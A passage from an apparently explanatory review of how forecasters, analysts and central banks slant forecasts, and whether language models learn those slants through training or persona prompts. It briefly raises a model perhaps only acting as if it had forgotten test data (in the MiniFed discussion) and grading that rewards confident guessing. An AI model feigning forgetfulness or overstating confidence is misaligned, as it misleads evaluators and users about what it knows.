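Confident wording is another way to influence readers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites earlier work in which people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers, and longer explanations made them more confident whether or not the answers were right. Asking a model to play an expert tends to produce this kind of detail. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared eight models' answers to the same tasks with and without a role such as cardiologist. In the answers with a role, most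 of the models gave slightly more specifics that nothing in the conversation supported. Ji and colleagues examined 321 such answers from one model and found that unsupported statistics were the most common problem, at 33%. The increase in unsupported specifics disappeared when they adjusted for length, so it came from longer answers. These findings suggest that a model writing as an expert could persuade readers more than its evidence warrants, even if the probability it gives is sound, though neither study tested this on forecasts.

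Choosing which scenario to describe in detail can have a similar effect. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of a debt crisis and writes three pages about how it would unfold may frighten readers more than one who gives a 20% chance in a single line. The forecaster may not intend this, since an unlikely disaster often deserves more explanation than the calm that is expected instead.

### When the motive does not carry over

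A model could copy an author's style without copying the author's slant. For example, it could write in a governor's reassuring tone but take its number from the latest data. In the inflation example, it would then give 4% under either persona. Ji and colleagues found some sign of this, in that models reproduced a role's tone more readily than its perspective. They treat the finding as descriptive only, because human raters and the automated judge agreed poorly about tone.

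*Prompting for Policy* (Iadisernia and Camassa, 2025) provides clearer evidence that data can anchor a numerical forecast. In the study, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters as 2,368 different economic experts. Every prompt for a given survey round included the same recent economic figures and the bank's latest press release. The answers hardly differed. Their standard deviation for the next year's inflation was typically 0.04 percentage points, compared with 0.24 for the human forecasters. Leaving out the expert descriptions did not measurably change accuracy.

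However, Iadisernia and Camassa had removed any description that expressed opinion or advocacy, including one of an economist "optimistic about" American growth. Their result therefore shows that changing a persona's biography barely moves a well-anchored forecast, but not that changing its motive would have as little effect. The anchor may also be slanted, because a central bank writes its press releases partly to shape expectations, and every persona was given the same one.

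Slants can also cancel out on average. If a model answers half the time as a governor who publishes 3% and half the time as an opposition politician who publishes 5%, its average forecast is the self-consistent 4%, but a user who asks only once still gets one of the two slanted forecasts.

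## Pundits, professional forecasters and analysts with a stake

A language model can copy a slant only if the forecasts it learned from contain one. For decades, economists and psychologists have compared human forecasts with outcomes and with one another. They have found that famous pundits tend to be overconfident, that independent economists' forecasts differ from the consensus more than company economists' do, and that bank analysts recommend shares their employers helped to sell. The analysts come closest to influencing what they forecast, because a recommendation can move the share's price.

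### Pundits

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years asking experts to predict political and economic events and then checking what happened. As Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*, each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes. For example, the outcomes might be GDP growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and an expert who gave seven points to the middle one was forecasting a 70% chance of it. According to Begley's *Why pundits get things wrong*, the study covered 82,361 predictions by 284 people.

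Accuracy did not depend on whether an expert had a doctorate, policy experience or access to classified information, but the experts whom the media featured most were the least accurate. A summary of Tetlock's book by CXO Advisory adds that prominent experts were also more overconfident, and that forecasters in general overestimated the probability that the status quo would change. This overestimate was larger for experts than for educated people forecasting outside their field. However, Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, warns against concluding that experts are useless, since other people did worse, though simple algorithms did better than both groups.

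Tetlock thinks the media encourage overconfidence. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he says that experts get attention by being strident and claiming to know more than they do. The correlation between media attention and overconfidence would also appear if producers preferred guests who were already overconfident. The experts in the study were answering a researcher's questions and had no public to influence, so their overconfidence is poor evidence that forecasters try to influence events. A columnist who predicts a war may hope to prevent it, but Tetlock's scores don't measure that intention.

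Tetlock's experts had to give numerical probabilities, which columnists seldom do. A sentence such as "the coalition could collapse by spring" is compatible with any outcome. Tetlock wrote in The Jerusalem Post's *The problem with punditry* that until recently nobody was tracking how accurate pundits were. The opinion columns in a model's training data therefore contain many confident or unfalsifiable predictions, and probably few that come with both a probability and a result.

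If someone then asks the model for a percentage, it has to turn vague words into a number. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* found that language models assigned higher probabilities than people did to both negatively and positively worded expressions of likelihood, and that larger models did not reliably do better. Suppose a columnist writes that a coup is "unlikely" and means 10%. A model that has learned from the column might report 20%, making the forecast more alarming than the columnist intended. The experiment tested the expressions themselves, so it is an inference that this happens in forecasts.

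Election forecasters usually publish probabilities, which may affect the result even if nobody wants them to. *Projecting Confidence* (2020), by Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, found that people shown a candidate's probability of winning were more certain of the result than people shown the projected share of the vote. In a separate game where voting cost money, players voted less often when the odds were lopsided. A real election differs from a game with small payments, and a lopsided forecast could discourage supporters of either candidate, so the direction of any effect is unclear. A language model that perfectly copied an honest election forecast would influence its readers in the same way, without having copied any intent to influence them.

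### Economists who sell their reputation

Economists at banks and consultancies forecast under their own names, and a correct forecast is good advertising for their employers. When President Clinton nominated Lawrence Meyer to the board of the Federal Reserve in 1996, newspapers mentioned that Meyer's firm had twice made the best forecast in Blue Chip Economic Indicators, a newsletter that collects predictions. Laster, Bennett and Geoum worked out in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* how a desire for such publicity affects forecasts when all the forecasters have the same information.

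If employers pay only for accuracy, every forecaster publishes the average expected outcome. Now suppose that employers pay only for publicity, and that the publicity is worth a fixed prize, split equally among the forecasters who get the figure exactly right. Take 100 forecasters who agree that growth has a 40% chance of being 2%, a 20% chance each of being 1% or 3%, and a 10% chance each of being 0% or 4%. If they all publish 2%, each has a 40% chance of winning a hundredth of the prize, which is worth 0.4% of it on average. A forecaster who switches to 4% has a 10% chance of winning the whole prize, which is worth 10% of it on average.

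Others have the same reason to switch, until 40 forecasters publish 2%, 20 publish 1%, 20 publish 3%, 10 publish 0% and 10 publish 4%. Every forecast is then worth 1% of the prize, so nobody gains by switching. Readers would see a wide range of forecasts from people who privately agree. The average is still 2%, because the high and low forecasts cancel out.

When employers value both accuracy and publicity, the model predicts that the forecasters with the most to gain from publicity will be furthest from the consensus. Laster and colleagues tested this with 1,197 forecasts of American growth that Blue Chip published between 1976 and 1995. On average, forecasts from economists at industrial companies, which mainly use forecasts for planning, differed from the consensus by 0.37 percentage points, while those from independent forecasters, who need to attract clients, differed by 0.82 points.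 The type of employer explained 10% of the variation in the size of these gaps but less than 1% of the variation in their direction.

Independent forecasters might also stray further from the consensus because they use unusual methods or are overconfident, and Laster and colleagues call their evidence for strategic behaviour indirect. Straying did make forecasts less accurate. Over the whole period, the consensus was more accurate than all but one of the 38 firms with long records.

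The gaps had no consistent direction, so the data show little sign of steering. However, the economist Takatoshi Ito found in 1990 that exchange rate forecasts leaned towards whatever would benefit the forecaster's employer. He called this "wishful expectations" and left open whether it was deliberate. Laster and colleagues point out that importers and exporters clearly gain or lose from exchange rates, while the categories of firm in their own study are harder to divide into winners and losers from growth. Their negative result therefore doesn't refute Ito's.

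They also mention an untested possibility, the "Rolodex hypothesis", named after the card file in which journalists kept phone numbers. A forecaster can become known as a permanent optimist or pessimist, whom journalists call whenever they want that view. That forecaster's predictions would all lean the same way even if the forecaster had no wish to change the economy. A model could learn the slant from the forecaster's name, and a reader could easily mistake it for an attempt to influence the economy.

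In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont found that forecasters make more radical and less accurate forecasts as they become older and more established. The data came from two decades of year-end predictions in Business Week, according to The University of Chicago Magazine, which quotes Lamont as saying that forecasters get paid for "their reputation".

*Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) contradicted Lamont's result using a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. It suggests that a difference in method between the two surveys could explain both results. Anonymity is a likely candidate, since Business Week printed names beside the forecasts and the Philadelphia survey does not reveal who gave which number. If so, an economist might give a bold forecast to a magazine and an ordinary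 one to the survey, and a model would learn different habits from the two sources.

Forecasters without an established reputation have a reason to stay close to the consensus. The economists Scharfstein and Stein argued in 1990 that people whose ability is uncertain may imitate others to seem well informed. If everyone makes the same mistake, observers may attribute it to bad luck rather than incompetence. Moving towards the consensus can also be sensible, because other people's forecasts contain information. Readers can't tell from the published number which reason a forecaster had.

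Research on company analysts fits this account. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Kubik, Solomon and Hong, 1998) found that older analysts make forecasts further from the consensus than younger analysts do. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) describes later work by the same economists, which found that young analysts were more likely than older ones to leave the profession after making bold or inaccurate forecasts.

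The theory that Marinovic and colleagues call reputational cheap talk predicts that once readers expect forecasters to move their forecasts towards the consensus, forecasts become imprecise and are no longer biased towards it on average. "Growth will be above average" gives a forecaster less room for small adjustments than "growth will be 3.4%", so readers have less reason to distrust it. Experts who have a precise estimate can therefore still use vague language out of concern for their reputation.

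Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested part of the theory in a laboratory. Participants reported on an uncertain event to evaluators, who judged how well informed each participant was by comparing the report with what happened. As the theory predicted, participants reported more honestly when the outcome was harder to guess, since a surprising report then looks less like a mistake. Some of their other behaviour did not fit the theory.

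In Iadisernia and Camassa's experiment, GPT-4o's forecasts did not vary as widely as human forecasts. However, its personas all received the same data, whereas human economists differ in both their information and their motives.

### Analysts and investors with a stake

Investment banks help companies sell shares to the public for the first time, which is called underwriting the offering. They also employ analysts who advise investors on what to buy. These analysts may be under pressure to recommend a client's shares, because the bank wants the client's future business and the client wants a high share price. A Morgan Stanley memo from the early 1990s described a policy against "negative or controversial comments about our clients". Michaely and Womack, in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, quote the memo and test whether such pressure affects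 what analysts recommend.

They collected 214 "buy" recommendations on companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. Analysts at the lead underwriter made 112 of these, and analysts at other firms made the rest. The table shows average share returns compared with those of companies of similar size.

| Period | Underwriter's analysts | Other analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
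| Three days around the recommendation | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| From the recommendation to 12 months later | −5.3% | +13.1% |

The underwriters' analysts tended to recommend shares that had been falling, when their clients most needed support. Prices rose on these recommendations, which suggests that a recommendation could move the price even if the analyst had a stake. The rise was smaller than for other analysts' recommendations, but the difference could be due to chance. A year later, the shares that underwriters' analysts had recommended were far behind those recommended by other analysts.

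Differences in skill don't explain the gap well, because 12 of the 14 major brokerage firms did better recommending companies that weren't their clients. Privileged information doesn't explain it either, since it should have made their recommendations of clients better. *Conflict or Credibility* (Spindler, 2006) nevertheless argues that conflicted research helped investors by letting banks signal favorable inside information that securities law made costly to communicate directly. The poor returns in Michaely and Womack's sample count against this, although the sample covers only two years of offerings.

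The analysts also rarely gave negative ratings. Of 360 recommendations, including changes of opinion, only three were "sell", and none came from an underwriter. Experienced readers allow for this. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, found that large investors tend to sell when an analyst says "hold", while small investors take recommendations more literally. A language model could use a rating in its literal sense or in the sense large investors infer, depending on the kind of text it is continuing.

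An underwriter's analyst might sincerely like a company, since banks choose to finance companies they believe in. Malmendier and Shanthikumar separated sincerity from strategy by comparing analysts' recommendations with their earnings forecasts. A sincere optimist should be optimistic in both, while a strategic analyst might exaggerate the recommendation, which small investors follow, but not the earnings forecast, which large investors follow and can check. Companies may even prefer a low earnings forecast shortly before they announce results, so that they can beat it.

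In data from 1993 to 2002, analysts affiliated with an underwriter gave recommendations above the consensus 69% of the time, compared with 54% for other analysts. Yet their earnings forecasts were lower than other analysts' forecasts. The affiliated analysts with the most optimistic recommendations also gave the most pessimistic forecasts, while unaffiliated analysts with more optimistic recommendations tended to give more optimistic forecasts too. Malmendier and Shanthikumar conclude that at least some affiliated analysts deliberately distort their recommendations. This mismatch is stronger evidence that analysts try to influence investors than a high average recommendation would be, because sincere optimism alone would not raise recommendations while lowering forecasts.

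The same analyst's recommendations can therefore lean upwards while their earnings forecasts lean downwards. If a model's share ratings were too optimistic, lowering all of its forecasts to compensate might make its earnings forecasts worse. Vague forecasts were not always more slanted, however. The affiliated analysts' long-term growth forecasts, which are hard to check, did not differ significantly from other analysts' forecasts.

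Employers can slant forecasts by favoring optimists, even if every analyst is sincere. Hong and Kubik followed the careers of analysts in a database of 12,336 people at 619 brokerage firms from 1983 to 2000. Extremely accurate analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move to a more prestigious firm. Among analysts of similar accuracy, unusually optimistic ones were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. Accuracy mattered less, and optimism more, for analysts who covered companies their own firms had underwritten.

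Hong and Kubik think that firms rewarded optimists because optimism promotes shares, which brings in underwriting business and trading commissions. A firm can hire analysts who already believe what it wants to publish, so nobody has to lie. A model trained on prestigious firms' reports might then learn optimism that is sincere but selected by employers. Readers would not be able to detect this influence from an individual report.

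### Talking one's book

Investors "talk their book" when they publish forecasts that favour positions they already hold. In the crudest version, they buy a share, praise it and sell after other people have pushed up the price. The defendants in an American fraud case allegedly made about $100 million this way from their social media followers.

Readers may keep trusting such people. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) shows that someone with private information can manipulate prices repeatedly without readers ever being certain of it, because honest people's information is unreliable too.

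For example, suppose an honest tipster correctly predicts whether a share will rise or fall 70% of the time. A dishonest one has equally good information but deliberately gives the opposite tip one time in five, so is right 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the time. Out of 20 tips, the honest one would get 14 right on average and the dishonest one about 12. Either one is almost equally likely to get exactly 13 right, so that score would barely help to tell them apart. If they had perfect information, a single wrong tip would expose the lie.

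A text predictor has the same problem as these readers. It might learn that some authors are less accurate than others, but an occasional lie in a long record looks much like ordinary error. The lies could also be the most important tips, because a manipulator has reason to save them for when the potential profit is largest.

The forecast may even come true. In *How Financial Markets Create Superstars*, Terovitis and Vladimirov (2022) model companies whose prospects improve when their share price is high, because a high price attracts employees, business partners and investors. Speculators with no good news about such a company can profit by inflating its price, which then helps the company succeed. Checking the outcome would make the forecaster look honest, as with the bank run forecasts described earlier. In their model, traders with negative information also find it hard to reverse the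 effect.

Short sellers profit when a stock's price falls. Some publish reports accusing a company of fraud or overvaluation after betting against it, and they usually disclose the bet. If the price then falls, the report may have revealed a real problem or may only have frightened shareholders. An author's financial interest doesn't make the forecast wrong, and even an exaggerated report can contain true accusations. But the disclosure makes the motive unusually visible, and a model could learn to associate that motive with pessimistic forecasts.

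### Analyst optimism in language models

*Fin-Bias* (Hu and Zhao, 2026) is the most direct recent test of whether language models reproduce analysts' opinions. Hu and Zhao collected 8,868 analyst reports, of which 72% rated the company bullish (expecting a good return) and only 0.3% bearish. They then classified the shares by later performance, and about 30% were bullish, 30% bearish and 40% neutral. The models had to read each report and give their own rating.

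When the first sentence contained the analyst's rating, GPT-5.1 gave the same rating 94.6% of the time. With that sentence removed, it still agreed 87.4% of the time. Much of this agreement could reflect the lack of variety in the ratings, since always answering "bullish" would have matched 72% of them. But GPT-5.1's higher rate suggests that it inferred the analyst's opinion, or reached the same one, from the rest of the report.

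In a third version, Hu and Zhao replaced the original rating with a false one that the report did not support. The models gave the false rating between 11% and 60% of the time, depending on the model, and GPT-5.1 did so 34% of the time. When GPT-5.1 saw no rating, it had disagreed with the original ratings only about 13% of the time, so the false rating probably changed its answer in at least a fifth of the reports.

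Following the analysts did not make the models accurate. The analysts' ratings matched later performance 33% of the time, and most models did about as well when they could see those ratings. Always answering "neutral" would have been right 40% of the time. GPT-4.1's accuracy was 33.9% when Hu and Zhao deleted only the rating, and 35.9% when they deleted every sentence that contained a strongly opinionated word. Most of the smaller models improved too.

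These results show that analysts' optimism can carry over into a model's answer when the prompt includes their report. They don't show that models learned a general optimism about companies in training, because every prompt contained an analyst's text. To test for that, researchers would have to give models the same financial facts without the analyst's selection and commentary.

The short seller persona in the experiment by Asaad and colleagues gives somewhat more direct evidence about learned habits. It had the strongest effect of the roles in their main comparison, making the models' readings more pessimistic. When all the roles read the same passages, the median model kept 89% of that effect. So the models must have learned how a short seller would read a company report, whether or not they had also learned the wish to lower the share price.

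### Overconfidence in language models

Like the pundits, language models are overconfident. A 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues, summarised in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), found that when models state their confidence in an answer, they mostly give figures between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Asking models for several possible answers with a probability for each made the stated probabilities more accurate.

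*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models are overconfident because they learn how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they express it. Applied to punditry, this would mean that a model that has read many confident columns is as confident as the columnists, without having learned that the famous ones are often wrong. The paper does not trace the overconfidence to any particular authors.

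Post-training is another possible explanation. *Hearsay or Fact?* cites theoretical work by Kalai and colleagues showing that tests which mark answers only as right or wrong reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. For example, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Training models to do well on such tests could make them overconfident even if their training data included nothing written by pundits.

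## Central bankers and forward guidance

Central bankers can try to lower inflation by raising interest rates, whereas an analyst who wants a share price to rise has to persuade investors to buy. Central bankers also openly use what they say about inflation and interest rates to change what people expect. Economists call central banks' public statements about likely future policy forward guidance.

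### From a statement to prices

A central bank directly controls only very short-term interest rates, such as the rate on overnight loans between banks. Few households or firms borrow overnight. Morris and Shin (2002) explain in *Social Value of Public Information* that monetary policy works mainly through asset prices, long-term interest rates and exchange rates, all of which depend on what investors expect the central bank to do next.

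Suppose the overnight rate is 4% and investors expect it to stay there for two years. A two-year loan will then cost about 4%, because a lender could earn that much by lending overnight repeatedly. Now the central bank says it expects to cut the rate to 3% in a year's time. If investors believe this, the two-year rate immediately falls to about 3.5%, although the overnight rate hasn't changed. Cheaper loans encourage people to spend more, and firms facing more demand raise their prices. An inflation forecast can also directly influence the prices and wages that firms and unions set, as in the earlier examples.

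The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States, relied heavily on forward guidance after the 2008 financial crisis, when its rate was near zero and it had no room to cut. In December 2008 it said it expected exceptionally low rates "for some time". In January 2012 it said it expected them to last "at least through late 2014".

Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012), in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*, tested whether the committee's statements move markets. They used the prices of futures, contracts whose value depends on later interest rates, to separate surprises about the current rate from surprises about future rates. News that raised expected future rates also raised the rates on government and corporate bonds, so it affected what companies pay to borrow. In a second analysis, covering 1996 to 2007, an unexpected rise of 0.01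 percentage points in the rate expected for the next quarter moved two-year and five-year government rates by about 0.02 points.

### Forecasts and promises

"Late 2014" could mean that the committee expected a weak economy until then and would keep rates low for that reason, or it could be a promise to keep rates low even if the economy recovered sooner. Campbell and colleagues call the first kind of guidance Delphic, after the oracle at Delphi, because it forecasts the economy and the likely policy without committing the central bank to anything. They call the second kind Odyssean, after Odysseus, who had himself tied to a mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens' song.

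A statement that rates will stay low can therefore be bad or good news. A Delphic statement leads people to expect a slump, while an Odyssean one leads them to expect a boom later, which gives them a reason to spend now.

An Odyssean promise is hard to make believable. By the time the central bank has to keep it, people have already done the extra spending, and the bank would rather raise rates to control inflation. If the public foresees this, the promise has no effect. The bank has only its reputation to hold it to the promise. In *Central bank reputation, cheap talk and transparency as substitutes for commitment*, Duffy and Heinemann had people play central bankers in a laboratory game and found that reputation was a poor substitute for a binding commitment.

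Professional forecasters seem to have treated much of the Federal Reserve's guidance as Delphic. Between 1994 and 2007, the Blue Chip forecasters responded to surprises about higher future rates by predicting less unemployment and more inflation. If they had seen the surprises as only changes of policy, they should have predicted the opposite. Campbell and colleagues infer that the forecasters thought the committee had seen signs of a stronger economy that the forecasters had missed. In a 2017 follow-up, *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes since the Financial Crisis*, Campbell, Fisher and colleagues attribute these reactions entirely to Delphic guidance. They also find that, from late 2011, Odyssean guidance appears to have increased economic activity and moved inflation closer to the target.

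A strategic forecast would look like Delphic guidance but differ from what the central bank believes. Neither Delphic nor Odyssean guidance has to be strategic, since a sincere Delphic statement matches the bank's belief and an Odyssean one works by changing what the bank will do. The Blue Chip forecasters' reactions suggest that a central bank might be tempted to publish a strategic forecast because readers who think the bank knows more than they do will revise their own forecasts.

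### The weight of a public statement

Morris and Shin show that people may rely on a public statement more than its accuracy warrants, even if everyone is rational. In their model, each person wants to act in a way that suits the true state of the economy, and also to stay close to what others do. If r is the importance of staying close to others, the best action is

(1 − r) × (expected state of the economy) + r × (expected average action)

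Each person has a private estimate, with precision β, and sees the same public estimate, with precision α. Precision is one divided by the variance of the error. In equilibrium, the weight on the public estimate is

α / (α + (1 − r)β)

For example, a firm's own research might suggest that prices will rise by 4%, while the central bank forecasts 2%. If the two estimates are equally precise, the firm raises its prices as follows.

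| Importance of matching others (r) | Weight on the central bank's forecast | Firm's price rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 2.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 2.2% |

The firm can't see its competitors' research, but it knows that they have seen the central bank's forecast, so that forecast is the better guide to what they will charge. An error in the forecast therefore has a large effect on prices, and a deliberate slant would have the same effect if nobody noticed it. Lowering the forecast by one point would lower the firm's price rise by 0.8 points when r is 0.75, compared with 0.5 points when the firm ignores its competitors.

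Morris and Shin concluded that more precise public information can sometimes leave people worse off. Svensson (2006) replied in a comment that this requires quite unusual conditions. People must put more weight on matching others (r) than on matching the economy (1 − r), and the public estimate must be less than (2r − 1)(1 − r) times as precise as a private one, which is at most one eighth. Central banks spend far more on studying the economy than any firm does, so Svensson thought it very unlikely that their information was that much less precise than a firm's.

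Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accepted Svensson's conclusions in their reply, but pointed out that the original model assumed independent errors. Publishing the central bank's best estimate can still do harm if a mistaken conventional wisdom affects both public and private estimates. The two sides disagreed about whether openness benefits society, but they used the same formula for how much weight people give to a public statement.

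Morris and colleagues also worried that a central bank looking to markets for information might see "merely its own reflection". Language models could have a similar problem. Journalists, analysts and company economists take account of official forecasts, so text by seemingly independent authors may repeat an official slant. In the example, even an economist who ignored what others thought would give the central bank's forecast half the weight. Asking a model to write as a neutral economist might therefore not remove the slant, although nobody appears to have measured this.

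### Do official forecasts lean towards the target?

A central bank that wants people to expect inflation near its target has a motive to publish forecasts close to that target. Granziera, Jalasjoki and Paloviita (2024), in *The Bias of the ECB Inflation Projections*, looked for signs of this in the European Central Bank's forecasts from 1999 to 2023. On average, the forecasts were neither too high nor too low. But when inflation was above about 1.8% at the time of the forecast, the bank tended to predict too little inflation over the next one to four quarters, by up to 0.37 percentage points. When inflation was below that level, it tended to predict slightly too much. They estimated the 1.8% threshold statistically, and it matches other researchers' estimates of the level the bank was really aiming for.

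Granziera and colleagues excluded the largest errors, so crises don't explain the result. They also tested whether the bias came from the bank's assumptions or from forecasting models. Mistaken assumptions about interest rates, exchange rates and oil prices accounted for only part of it, and standard forecasting models had the opposite bias, predicting too much inflation when inflation was high. The remaining explanation is the forecasters' judgement, which could be sincere or strategic. Granziera and colleagues suggest that the bank may have been managing expectations, but they call this a conjecture.

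Studies of other central banks have found similar patterns. Seong and Lee (2026), in *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?*, found a bias once they accounted for whether inflation was below target when the bank made its forecast. Charemza and Ladley (2016), in *Central banks' forecasts and their bias*, found that forecasts prepared for rate-setting committees may lean towards the target, but found no clear evidence of this in other inflation forecasts. In their model, someone may manipulate the forecasts that committee members use when they vote, possibly to influence colleagues rather than the public.

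On the other side, Conrad, Enders and Müller judge the European Central Bank's forecasts to be unbiased and efficient, though they contain little information beyond three quarters ahead (*Inflation Forecast Targeting Revisited*, 2025). Unbiased means that the errors average zero, which can happen because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Efficiency is a stronger claim, since it normally means that nobody could have predicted the errors from information available at the time.

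A central bank can also have an honest reason to forecast inflation near its target. Goodhart and Pradhan (2025), in *A snapshot of Central Bank (two-year) forecasting*, point out that central banks normally set interest rates to bring inflation to the target within two years. A bank that expected to miss would change its policy, so its two-year forecast should generally be close to the target. This explains less of the bias that Granziera and colleagues found, because that bias was at shorter horizons, where policy has had less time to work. But officials who sincerely overestimate how quickly their policy works would make the same errors as officials who deliberately forecast inflation closer to the target than they expect.

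If shading a forecast moves the outcome towards it, the forecast error is smaller than the shading. In the earlier example of an author who wants low inflation, the error was only half the shading, because inflation moved halfway towards the published number. If people responded as strongly to the European Central Bank's forecasts, an error of 0.37 points would mean that the bank had shaded its forecast by 0.74 points.

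### When the speaker decides the event

Unlike other forecasters, central bankers help decide the events they forecast. Committee members vote on interest rates, and their speeches explain how they are likely to vote, so imitating a member accurately is a sensible way to predict the next decision. Inflation is different because the committee can influence it but can't choose it.

Suppose a governor plans to leave interest rates unchanged and publishes an inflation forecast of 3%, while privately expecting 3.5%. A model that imitates the governor perfectly will predict the interest rate correctly, but its inflation forecast will be half a point below what the governor expects. Testing the model only on interest rate decisions would make it look reliable. Training models to imitate the governor more closely wouldn't correct the low forecast, because they would also copy the slant more closely.

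Forecasts of interest rates more than a few months ahead fall somewhere in between. If a model repeats an official's statement that rates will stay low for two years, the accuracy of the model's forecast depends on whether the official was forecasting or promising, and on whether the committee keeps its promises.

### Simulated rate-setters

Researchers have built several simulations of the Federal Open Market Committee with language models. The most detailed, *A Persona-based Rate Action Index* (Helm and Dassori, 2026), draws on speeches, testimony, meeting transcripts and press conferences by 17 of the committee's 19 current participants. A language model condensed these into 24,333 short records, each with one sentence stating the speaker's position. To simulate each official, Helm and Dassori gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the official's biography and a search function that found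 the official's statements most relevant to each question.

The retrieved statements did more than the biographies to make the personas distinct. Helm and Dassori asked every persona the same 30 questions and trained a classifier to identify which persona had answered. Guessing would be right 6% of the time. With biographies alone, the classifier was right 13% of the time, and it did worse than guessing on five personas. With three retrieved statements per question, it was right 48% of the time. More text didn't make a persona easier to identify. Jeffrey Schmid had only 83 records but was the easiest to identify, at 93%, while Jerome Powell, then the chair, had 9,855 records and was among the hardest. Helm and Dassori suggest that this is because the chair and the governors tend to hold similar positions.

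They then ranked the personas from doves, who favour lower interest rates, to hawks, who favour higher ones. The ranking agreed with the officials' reputations in the news, with a Kendall's tau of 0.63. Tau is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of officials and −1 when they disagree on every pair, so 0.63 means that the rankings agreed on about four pairs in five. But averaging each official's statements, without having the model write anything, gave the same result.

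To predict decisions, Helm and Dassori added current inflation, unemployment and interest rates to each question, and measured how hawkish the personas' answers were on average. From 2022 to 2025, this index correctly predicted whether the committee would raise, hold or cut rates 69% of the time, compared with 47% for always predicting a hold. A statistical model given the same economic figures was right 50% of the time. Asking the personas directly how they would vote was right 53% of the time, so their general attitudes predicted decisions better than their stated votes. The persona of Powell alone did as well as the whole group.

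The index also moved ahead of the interest rate. Its correlation was 0.42 with the rate at the time of a meeting and 0.84 with the rate eight meetings later. Helm and Dassori describe this as a lead of about three quarters of a year, although eight meetings normally take a full year.

A simpler rule, predicting that the committee would repeat its previous decision, was right 78% of the time. That rule fails whenever the committee changes course, while the index predicted two of the seven changes, though it missed all six cuts. GPT-4o-mini's training data ended in late 2023, so that data may have included some of the outcomes. For later meetings, the index predicted decisions no better than always predicting a hold, though it still moved before the rate did. Powell was chair throughout the test, but Kevin Warsh now leads the Federal Reserve and, according to the Atlantic Council, has launched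 five task forces to study possible overhauls, so the link between what officials say and what they do may change.

An earlier simulation shows how easily the outcome can leak into such a test. *MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4o-mini play five voting officials, an economist and a lawyer at the eight meetings of 2018. The officials read economic reports, debated and voted, and six of the eight decisions matched the real ones. But the model could already answer a question about Cleveland car dealers from one of the 2018 reports, and it had probably learned the committee's decisions too. When the researchers told it to forget the meetings, it gave mostly wrong answers about the dealers, but it may have been acting as if it had forgotten. The sample prompt for Powell in May 2018 also included the viewpoint "Keep interest rates unchanged", which was the committee's actual decision.

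Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa (2025), in *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs for Monetary Policy Decision*, assigned attitudes instead of biographies to seven copies of GPT-4o-mini, ranging from strongly hawkish to strongly dovish. The copies predicted the committee's decision, then revised their predictions after seeing one another's. The researchers chose 60 meetings at which the decision differed from those before and after, which made the task harder. The group was right 31 times, while always predicting a hold would have been right 30 times. The group correctly predicted some raises and cuts, and never predicted a raise when the committee cut or a cut when it raised.

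The assigned attitudes also changed what the copies predicted. Before the debate, the strong hawk predicted a rate rise at 33 of the 60 meetings and the strong dove at 15, although both had the same data and the same instruction to predict what the central bank would do. After the debate, the numbers were 30 and 4. This resembles steering, because the copy assigned to favor higher rates predicted them more often. But the copies had no public to influence, and the prompt introduced the attitude as "a prior belief of central bank policy", so the model may have taken it as information about the central bank rather than as its own preference.

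None of these studies tested whether a simulated official changes a forecast to influence its audience. Helm and Dassori asked for opinions, such as whether low inflation should take priority over employment, and the other two studies collected votes or predictions of the committee's decision. A later section describes an experiment in which a model wrote an inflation forecast for Powell as part of a story.

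Models may learn the difference between private and public forecasts from the Federal Reserve's documents. The Fed publishes committee members' projections straight away but keeps its staff's forecasts confidential for five years, as Granziera and colleagues note. A model's training text could therefore include both for older meetings. Researchers could ask a simulated official for the same inflation forecast in a confidential memo and in a press statement. If the forecast in the press statement were closer to the target, that would suggest the model had learned to adjust to the audience, though it could instead have learned that staff economists and committee members disagree.

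## Persona prompts and simulated panels

A persona prompt gives a language model a role before the question, typically with a line such as "You are an economist who studies monetary policy in the euro area." In the weighted mixture described earlier, this line raises the weight of authors who fit the description, so the model should answer more as they would.

A persona could change how accurate a forecast is, for example by leading the model to write as someone who knows the subject. It could also change the direction of the error. If inflation turns out to be 4%, forecasts of 3% and 5% are equally inaccurate, but only 3% would suit a central bank governor who wants firms to hold their prices down. Most experiments with personas measured the size of the errors, not the direction, so they could miss a persona that slanted forecasts if it was no less accurate than a neutral one.

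Most of these experiments used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Much stronger models have since replaced them, and the results may not hold for those.

### A simulated European survey

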